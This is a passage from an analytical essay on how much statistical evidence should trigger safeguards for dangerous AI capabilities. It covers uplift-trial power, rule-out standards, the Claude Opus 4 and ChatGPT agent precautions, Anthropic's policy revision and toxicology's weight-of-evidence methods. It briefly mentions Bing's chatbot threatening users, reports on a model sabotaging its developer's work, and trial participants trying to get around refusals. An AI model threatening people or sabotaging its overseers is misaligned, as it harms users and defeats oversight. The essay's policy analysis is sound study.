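These are large effects. At 0.70 standard deviations, the average person with the model would outscore about 76% of the people without it, and at 1.1 about 87%. The correction cuts the trial's power from 80% to about 27% for an effect of 0.70, and from 55% to 9% for an effect of 0.5. OpenAI conceded that its trial could detect only very large effects.

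A requirement for significance therefore gives a developer that designs its own trial a bad incentive. A small trial with many outcomes will probably find nothing significant, and the developer can then release the model without restrictions.

### Better settings for the same test

Supporters of significance testing can accept all this and still keep the test by choosing different error rates. The table shows this for a one-sided test that has to detect an effect of half a standard deviation.

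| False-alarm rate | Missed-danger rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 50 |
| 5% | 20% | 50 |
| 5% | 5% | 87 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 94 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 124 |

With 50 people per group, a developer can swap the usual rates of false alarms and missed dangers without recruiting anyone else. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least 95% power at the 5% level in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They say this inverts the usual priorities of behavioural science, but it only makes the two error rates equal. If missed dangers are much worse than false alarms, the first row of the table is closer to what their argument supports.

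Pre-registration would have prevented most of the dispute over GPT-4. Researchers who pre-register a trial record their main outcome and their analysis before they collect any data. With a single main outcome, they don't need to correct for multiple comparisons. Since a detailed plan for a bioweapons trial could be dangerous to publish, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted archives and review them before the trial starts.

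A test with a single main outcome may miss a danger that lies elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues found that uplift differed between types of weapon. For at least one type, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new plans and revised plans. A sensible compromise is to register one main outcome for each type of weapon and treat all other results as leads for further testing. Amazon required uplift on both new and revised plans, but requiring success on several outcomes at once makes missed dangers more likely. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

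Very large studies have the opposite problem, because even trivial effects can be statistically significant in them. Amazon's rule dealt with this by also requiring a gain of at least 10% of the scale. On OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, that would be 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have fallen just short.

### Requiring developers to show safety

A more far-reaching fix is to reverse the null hypothesis, so that the evaluator starts by assuming the model provides dangerous uplift and the developer has to produce evidence against this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a philosophical basis for this approach. Safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, so the paper treats a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. A test is severe only if it would probably have exposed any danger that existed, so a trial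 with low power cannot support such a claim.

The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest uplift that would be acceptable. An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out an effect above the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out an equally large effect in the opposite direction. If both succeed, the effect is close enough to zero to ignore. A non-inferiority test uses only one one-sided test. Drug companies use it to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set amount. For dangerous capabilities, the first test is enough, because the evaluator only needs to rule out an unacceptable increase in would-be attackers' competence.

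The evaluator adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated uplift and checks whether the total is below the margin. If the margin is half a standard deviation and the model has no effect, the developer would pass this test only 55% of the time with 25 people per group, and about 80% of the time with 50. Because a smaller trial makes the developer less likely to pass, the test removes the incentive to run small trials.

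A careless trial could still help the developer, because almost anything that goes wrong makes the two groups look more alike. In OpenAI's study, some participants who had GPT-4 never used it, and students spent time trying to get around its refusals. Adding participants would make the misleading result look more precise without fixing these problems. A developer that wants to prove safety this way should also have to show that participants knew how to use the model, did use it and had access to its full capabilities.

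Choosing the margin is also difficult. OpenAI admitted that nobody yet knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that might matter. With that margin, the models in Zhang's trial of novices would fail a reversed test, because the interval around the improvement extended above fivefold.

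Researchers can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in testing whether language models can report on their own internal processing. A developer could likewise state that its trial rules out any uplift above, say, 0.6 standard deviations, and regulators could compare that figure with their own limit.

Proving safety takes a great many prompts when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000. An evaluator tries 520 prompts and gets no harmful answers. This result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so someone who began with even odds should still give the higher rate a 44% chance. By the paper's formula, shifting the odds by a factor of ten would take about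 4,600 prompts without a harmful answer.

### Error bars for benchmark scores

Chance affects benchmark scores too, because a different set of questions would have produced a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points and a 95% interval that extends about nine points either side.

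The confidence interval should be wider if the questions come in related groups, such as several about the same passage of text. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can compare them more precisely by measuring the difference on each question. Even then, in Miller's worked example, evaluators need 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between models, which is far more than many specialised benchmarks contain.

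The standard formula for sampling error fails on small benchmarks. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a set of simulated cyberattacks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian credible interval. Both put the upper limit on this model's success rate at about 16%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

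Error bars also show how the evidence standard affects the decision. The Wilson interval for the model that answered 70 of 100 questions runs from about 60% to 78%. Suppose its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose true ability is 75% or more. If the developer requires significant evidence of danger, it adds them only when the whole interval lies above 75%, so this model gets none. If it requires significant evidence of safety, it adds them unless the whole interval lies below 75%, so this model gets them.

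### The call for evidence-based AI policy

Similar disagreements arise over AI regulation. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That same year, in an essay that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

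In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors set out what this would involve. They want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. They do not insist on statistical significance and note that standards differ between fields. Health policy relies heavily on randomised trials, while economic policy also draws on theory and forecasts. They also want governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similarly broad view, counting simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm.

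Casper and colleagues, responding to the 2024 essay, object that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the essay's seventeen authors had company ties that the essay did not disclose. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company resist regulation and later regretted it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

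Green's "always" goes too far. If an industry benefits from demanding evidence, the demand deserves close examination, but it isn't necessarily wrong. Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on some uses. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these help produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

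The two groups agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want governments to collect evidence now and accept that the policies that commit governments most need more of it. They leave open how much evidence should justify actions in between, such as output filters or a three-month delay. A regulator could reasonably require a statistically significant result before ordering a delay, but only if it made sure developers ran trials large enough to produce one.

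## The case for acting unless danger is ruled out

A developer that waits for a significant result treats uncertainty as a reason to delay action. Governments rejected that reasoning for environmental harm in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This weak form of the precautionary principle rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it does not specify when to act or how much to spend.

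The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and declared that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear it. The UN's World Charter for Nature had gone further in 1982, with a rule that activities should not proceed if people do not fully understand their potential harms. An AI developer following the strong form would keep safeguards on after an inconclusive test, whereas under a rule requiring statistical significance it would leave them off.

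Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so a usable version of this standard must specify how improbable the danger has to be. In the earlier example, filters were worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded about 0.3%. But a developer that has the numbers to calculate such a threshold can use the decision rule and doesn't also need a precautionary principle. Defenders of precaution are mostly concerned with cases where nobody has those numbers.

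### When the worst case should decide

Jeffrey complained that nobody had explained when it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered an answer in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), building on John Rawls's conditions for the same rule. On his account, the rule makes sense when people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger.

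Output filters on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon come close to meeting all four conditions. A pandemic would be unacceptable, and the worry is realistic enough that every safety framework published by a leading developer as of July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic also acknowledges an internal debate about how large the risk is, and even whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it. The developer gives up little by adding the filters, which block some requests and use some computing power.

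A halt to training is a much harder case. It sacrifices medical research, better software defences and revenue, which people care a good deal about. If a less careful developer took the lead during the halt, halting might also have an unacceptable worst case, and Gardiner's conditions would then not settle whether to halt.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that conditions this strict make the argument trivial, since a society should obviously remove an uncertain risk of catastrophe if it can do so while giving up almost nothing, but it rarely gets the chance. He is right that the conditions settle only the easy cases. A rule for those cases is still worth having, because engineers still have to choose between safeguards that take little effort and other work.

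### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's better-known objection, developed in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, they protect patients from side effects but leave others untreated. A developer that withholds a model able to find software flaws keeps it from attackers, but also from people who would have used it to fix those flaws. Each choice creates a risk that nobody has ruled out. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers, usually vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the rest.

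Daniel Steel argued in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat. For him, this means that a version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also condemn it, and that people should prefer the least costly precaution that passes this test.

To apply the test, people must decide how much harm and how much evidence should trigger action, then apply the same thresholds to the precaution itself. Suppose a developer decides to act on any plausible route to mass casualties. A model that might help novices make a pathogen provides such a route, but filters that sometimes refuse a biology student's question do not, so the principle supports the filters and gives no reason against them. Sunstein's objection fails here because he counted every risk equally, however small.

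The objection is stronger against a halt. If halting could plausibly let a less careful developer take the lead and cause mass casualties, the principle rules out both halting and continuing. The developer deciding whether to halt can avoid this contradiction by requiring more evidence than a plausible mechanism, but it must apply the same standard to the dangers of the model and the dangers of a halt.

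Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability people cannot estimate, provided that people also consider the downsides of the precautions. In practice, his position is close to Steel's. Both would readily approve filters when the evidence is weak, but would want to know what else a halt might cause.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic built a rule-out standard into its safety policy. In Anthropic's 2025 summary, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. The October 2024 version, quoted in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, required staff to write an "affirmative case" that the model was far enough below the threshold.

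In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The relevant threshold for requiring these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the existing ASL-2 protections.

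The main experiment was the planning trial mentioned earlier, with 8 to 10 people per group. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had estimated that risk would stay acceptable if a model raised scores by a factor of 2.8 or less, and that a fivefold increase would add significant risk.

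The internet group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. People with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, plus or minus 11, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, plus or minus 13. Sonnet 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.70 and Opus 4 by a factor of 2.53. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the danger out. The statistics support that judgement, because the 95% interval for Opus 4's improvement extends well above 2.8 on either reading of the ranges around the averages. It runs from about 1.4 to 4.4 if those ranges are 95% intervals, and from about 1.8 to 3.6 if they show how much individual scores varied.

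The gap between the Opus 4 and internet groups was also statistically significant on both readings, so someone who required significance would have agreed that the model helped people write better plans. The disagreement would have been over how large an improvement matters and who should get the benefit of the doubt when a small trial cannot measure the improvement precisely.

In this trial, no model could have reached the fivefold improvement that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The internet group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement. The trial could have cleared a model or left its status uncertain, but a developer that waited for a fivefold improvement before acting would not have acted on any result.

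Other tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the internet score is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

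Deloitte's specialists also spent three days trying to get help from Opus 4 with weapons development. They reported that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tried. But Opus 4 did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

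Anthropic did not apply its standard strictly. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% line on both virology tasks, so those tests had not ruled out danger for that model either. If the ranges in the planning trial are 95% intervals, the upper end for Sonnet 4 was about 3.0, also above the acceptable level. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 partly because it scored below the 80% line for ruling danger in, the criterion a sceptic would use. Anthropic also had Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4. The decision was sensible, but it depended on comparing several kinds of evidence, and a strict rule would have put both models under ASL-3.

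Anthropic also had some reassuring evidence from a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people, which found no sign that Claude helped. But the procedures were basic, and even the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to improve results. Their success also suggested that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle to novices than many experts had assumed.

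The precaution was easy to justify under Steel's test. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its main parts as AI classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, a reward scheme for people who find ways around them, and tighter security for the model's weights. The classifiers required only moderate extra computing power. Anthropic had also decided after its previous release to prepare these protections for its next leading model, whether or not that model proved to need them, so most of the work was under way when the results came in. The company said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

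Anthropic never reached that conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, who led the company's later rewrite of the policy, reported more than nine months afterwards in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. It could not make a good case that the risk was low either. Under a rule-out standard, a provisional measure can easily become permanent, because it stays in place until someone produces evidence of safety, which may never happen. That is tolerable for filters, but if the measure were a delayed release, the model would never come out.

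### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. High was the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

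As with Opus 4, the tests of ChatGPT agent gave conflicting results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, chosen because OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually got them wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the two models were equally able and the questions equally hard, a score of four or more would occur about 5% of the time, right at the usual cut-off for statistical significance. On the hard questions from SecureBio's virology test, ChatGPT agent did no better than o3.

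Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could save people with laboratory experience days of research. They also found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI's best argument was that its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and several small improvements could together carry a model across it even if each looked minor. A rule requiring statistical significance can easily miss this. Suppose each new model adds uplift of 0.2 standard deviations over its predecessor. A trial with 25 people per group would detect any one of these steps only about 17% of the time. After five steps the total would be one standard deviation, which the same trial would detect 97% of the time if it compared the latest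 model with the internet alone. Anthropic guards against this drift by judging uplift against the tools available in 2023.

OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, were fairly cheap. They included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quoted one OpenAI researcher saying that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision in its *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. OpenAI later classified GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, again without definitive evidence.

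### The threshold that Anthropic struggled to rule out

Neither decision tested what a developer would do if precaution required it to stop. Anthropic's policy had thresholds that could have required a stop, and the company thought its models might cross them soon.

One threshold for AI research was, according to GovAI, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when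 it launched the previous model.

Doubt about whether a model had crossed the biological weapons threshold had been enough to trigger the protections. For AI research, Anthropic treated the model as below the threshold despite the doubt, but still did much of what the threshold would have required. This was a reasonable compromise, since a report takes little effort. The dispute over whether models were already speeding up AI research grew later in the year.

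Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In the old one, it had promised to keep the risks of its own models acceptable, by pausing if necessary. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it instead promised to report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead. It also promised to publish safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments", and to keep protections for biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. The research threshold that had been hard to rule out for Opus 4.6 was replaced with a much higher one, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

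In its new policy, Anthropic keeps the rule-out standard as a recommendation to the industry. It still thinks developers of very capable models should have to make a "strong argument" that those models will not cause a catastrophe, but it will not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's official reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused to add protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is Sunstein's objection applied to a pause. Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

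Karnofsky, giving his own views, put more emphasis on flaws in the old policy's design. He described a wide "grey zone" in which a developer can neither make a good case that its model is safe nor persuade others that it is dangerous. He expected Anthropic to be in this zone for a long time. He thought a pause there would probably look like a false alarm and would not prompt governments to act.

He also thought the policy was distorting the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would force a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call. This is a serious problem for any rule-out standard that a company applies to itself. The company has the strongest incentive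 to rule out danger when the precaution would hurt it most, which makes its findings least trustworthy in the most important cases.

Some of the required protections were also infeasible. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models' weights from state-backed hackers by then without pausing or something close to it. He cited a RAND study that found the highest security level it described was not currently possible.

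He credits the old policy with one partial success. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for biological and chemical weapons without something like it, because the work needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He concludes that a public safety target works well if it is ambitious but achievable.

### What the critics say

Critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable, but they complain that Anthropic had benefited from people believing in it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound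 the company. Hubinger replied that he had only been saying that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and that Anthropic could always change them.

Karnofsky points out that early proposals for such policies included an escape clause for a developer whose competitors were rushing ahead. Anthropic's earlier policy had one too, which Mowshowitz quotes. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy goes further by allowing Anthropic to reach a dangerous level of ability before anyone else.

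Anthropic had made smaller retreats before. In its first policy, it promised to define the next level of protections, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported on the day of Opus 4's release that the company had dropped this promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked and that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor.

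### Did the standard fail, or did it become too expensive?

There is good evidence that this standard gets harder to apply as models improve. The simplest way to rule out a danger is to show that the model fails a test a dangerous model would pass, but this stops working once models pass the test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly come to score near the maximum, and well above human experts, on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Even Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic considered safe to release under ASL-2, had beaten the expert average on a test of virology troubleshooting. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

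Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because it decided that pausing unilaterally would be a mistake. Weak tests do not explain the decision, because under a rule-out standard, a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous must take the precaution. Anthropic did so with Opus 4, when the precaution was a set of classifiers. It could have kept the rule for the higher thresholds and accepted that it would probably have to pause. Instead, it removed the obligation before any model triggered it.

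The critics are right that Anthropic dropped the standard when it was about to constrain the company, and Karnofsky says much the same. He had been pressing for the change for about a year, so the trouble with Opus 4.6 did not cause it. He wanted to act before the old commitments forced a choice between pausing and publicly invoking the escape clause. He and the critics mainly disagree about whether a pause by one company would have made the world safer.

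Anthropic held its argument against pausing to a lower standard of evidence than its old policy had set for its models. It assumed that a pause would let less careful developers set the pace, but did not estimate how likely this was or how much harm it would do. The assumption is plausible, and under Steel's test a plausible catastrophe from pausing has to count if a plausible catastrophe from continuing does. But as one commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out, Anthropic also had a financial interest in believing it. According to GovAI, however, the company will adopt stronger protections if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

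The argument is also weaker against steps short of a pause. A developer that releases a model to a limited group of customers, or delays a release by a month for further testing, falls much less far behind its competitors. OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 shows that a developer can take expensive precautions against a danger it has merely failed to rule out. But its pause in some training lasted only two weeks and followed a security incident, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a year-long pause.

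A company that voluntarily keeps a costly rule-out standard has to judge its own models, pay for the result and hope that its rivals do the same. GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's new policy at first, but came to think the company was right to be honest about a commitment it probably would not have kept. They also argued that a company that blames its competitors' behaviour should push harder for regulation that binds them all. Karnofsky agrees that companies cannot handle this alone, and Anthropic's new policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

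## The case for weighing all the evidence, as toxicology does

Anthropic based its decisions about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of evidence, none of which was conclusive alone. Toxicologists often face the same problem. They cannot ethically give people a suspected carcinogen to see who gets cancer, just as AI developers cannot ethically ask novices to build a real weapon. Toxicologists instead use a weight-of-evidence assessment, which combines studies of people who happened to be exposed to the substance, animal experiments, and laboratory work on its effects on cells.

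Weighing all the evidence can make a finding more or less alarming. Several results may be convincing together even if none is statistically significant alone, but a significant result may look like chance if five similar studies found nothing.

### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

Many toxicologists still start from *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to link smoking to lung cancer. Hill (1965) offered nine viewpoints for judging whether one thing causes another when the two clearly go together and chance is an unlikely explanation.

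He put the strength of the association first. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and any hidden factor big enough to explain that should have been easy to spot. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, and a difference in diet or exercise might explain that.

Hill next considered consistency, meaning that different people have found the association in different places and by different methods. Repeating one method adds less, because every repetition can share the same flaw. Hill's example was a study that asked ulcer and hernia patients in hospital about recent crises at home and compared their answers. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. Researchers would therefore find more crises among the ulcer patients however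 often they repeated the study.

Hill's third viewpoint was specificity, whether the harm is confined to particular people and diseases. The remaining six were whether the exposure came before the disease, whether more exposure brings more disease, whether a biological mechanism is plausible, whether the explanation fits what is already known about the disease, whether removing the exposure reduces the disease, and whether a similar cause has a similar effect. On the last point, he thought that after thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, doctors should accept weaker evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy.

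A case can be strong even with several of these missing. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners from nickel refineries in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer over ten years, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Deaths from other causes were about normal. Nobody had identified the responsible substance, and until shortly before Hill's lecture animal experiments had given no support. He still doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard.

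Hill refused to turn his viewpoints into rules. He also held that none was indispensable, which goes slightly too far, since a cause has to come before its effect. For him, the question was whether some other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect.

Hill gave significance tests a small part in this. He said they are useful as a reminder of what chance can do, but add nothing else to the proof. His 1930 study of Lancashire cotton mills had 36 tables and no significance tests, because workers in the dustiest room had over three times as much respiratory illness as their colleagues. He also complained that researchers far too often deduce "no difference" from "no significant difference", a mistake readers could make with OpenAI's GPT-4 study. But few of the disputed results from AI trials are nearly as clear as those from the cotton mills, so evaluators still need to work out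 what chance could explain.

### How much evidence for which action

Hill ended by asking what should follow from a finding of causation. He thought scientists should judge the evidence without regard to the consequences, but that in practice people who have to act will want different standards for different actions.

Hill thought slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, because little harm would follow if the suspicion proved wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed. Even then, he did not think anyone had to answer every critic before acting.

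This resembles the decision rule, which requires stronger evidence when the consequences of a false alarm are worse. Hill said much less about the consequences of missing a danger, and this weakens his smoking example. By his figures, doctors who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at a rate of 2.27 per 1,000 a year, against 0.07 for non-smokers. Because smoking did so much harm, the rule could justify firm action on weaker evidence than he asked for. A developer would make the same mistake if it demanded very strong evidence before halting a training run simply because a halt is expensive.

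### How the cancer agency combines three kinds of evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has the kind of rules that Hill avoided. The current version is in the preamble to its Monographs, which assess possible causes of cancer (IARC, 2019). For each volume, a group of experts without conflicts of interest meets for about eight days. Subgroups review three streams of evidence (human, animal and mechanistic), and then the whole group agrees on ratings and combines them.

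Human evidence is *sufficient* if studies have established a causal link and ruled out chance, bias and confounding (when something else connected to the exposure explains the disease) with reasonable confidence. It is *limited* if a causal link is credible but the studies could not rule out these other explanations. It is *inadequate* if the studies are too poor, inconsistent or imprecise to support a conclusion, or if there are no studies.

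Animal evidence is normally sufficient if a substance increases cancer in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-run study can be enough if cancers increase in both sexes. Mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a substance might cause cancer, is strong if several kinds of experiment agree, for example, that the substance has key characteristics of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation.

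The group then combines the three ratings.

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
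| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Anything weaker | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 3, not classifiable |

There are exceptions. A substance can reach Group 2A because it closely resembles known carcinogens, and it can drop a group if there is strong evidence that it causes cancer in animals through a mechanism that does not operate in humans.

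A substance can therefore be "probably carcinogenic" even when studies of people have not settled the question. IARC (2024) put talc in Group 2A because it found limited evidence that talc causes ovarian cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence, partly from work on human cells. At the same meeting, the experts put acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, in Group 1 because of human evidence about lung cancer.

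Weighing the streams of evidence together makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Women who use talc may differ from other women in ways that affect their risk of cancer, and laboratory animals may respond differently from people, but neither possibility can explain the other stream's findings. Similarly, an inconclusive uplift trial could support a serious warning about an AI model if a different kind of test, with different weaknesses, also gave a worrying result.

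The group names are easy to misread. "Probably" has no numerical meaning in this system, so Group 2A does not imply a probability above 50%. The groups also rank the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the danger, so two substances in Group 1 may differ enormously in how many cancers they cause. Group 3 often means that nobody has done the research, and it does not mean that a substance is safe. A developer could not use a classification like this in the decision rule, which needs a probability and an estimate of the harm.

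### Assembling, weighing and integrating

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, asks its scientists to use an approach closer to what the rule needs. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) divides the assessment into three steps.

Assessors first find the evidence, select what to use and group similar studies into lines of evidence. They then weigh it for reliability, which is how far the information is correct, and relevance, which is how much it would help to answer the question if it were entirely correct. The Los Alamos trial was highly relevant to whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but with ten participants it was not very reliable. A large multiple-choice benchmark measures knowledge more precisely but is less relevant to laboratory work.

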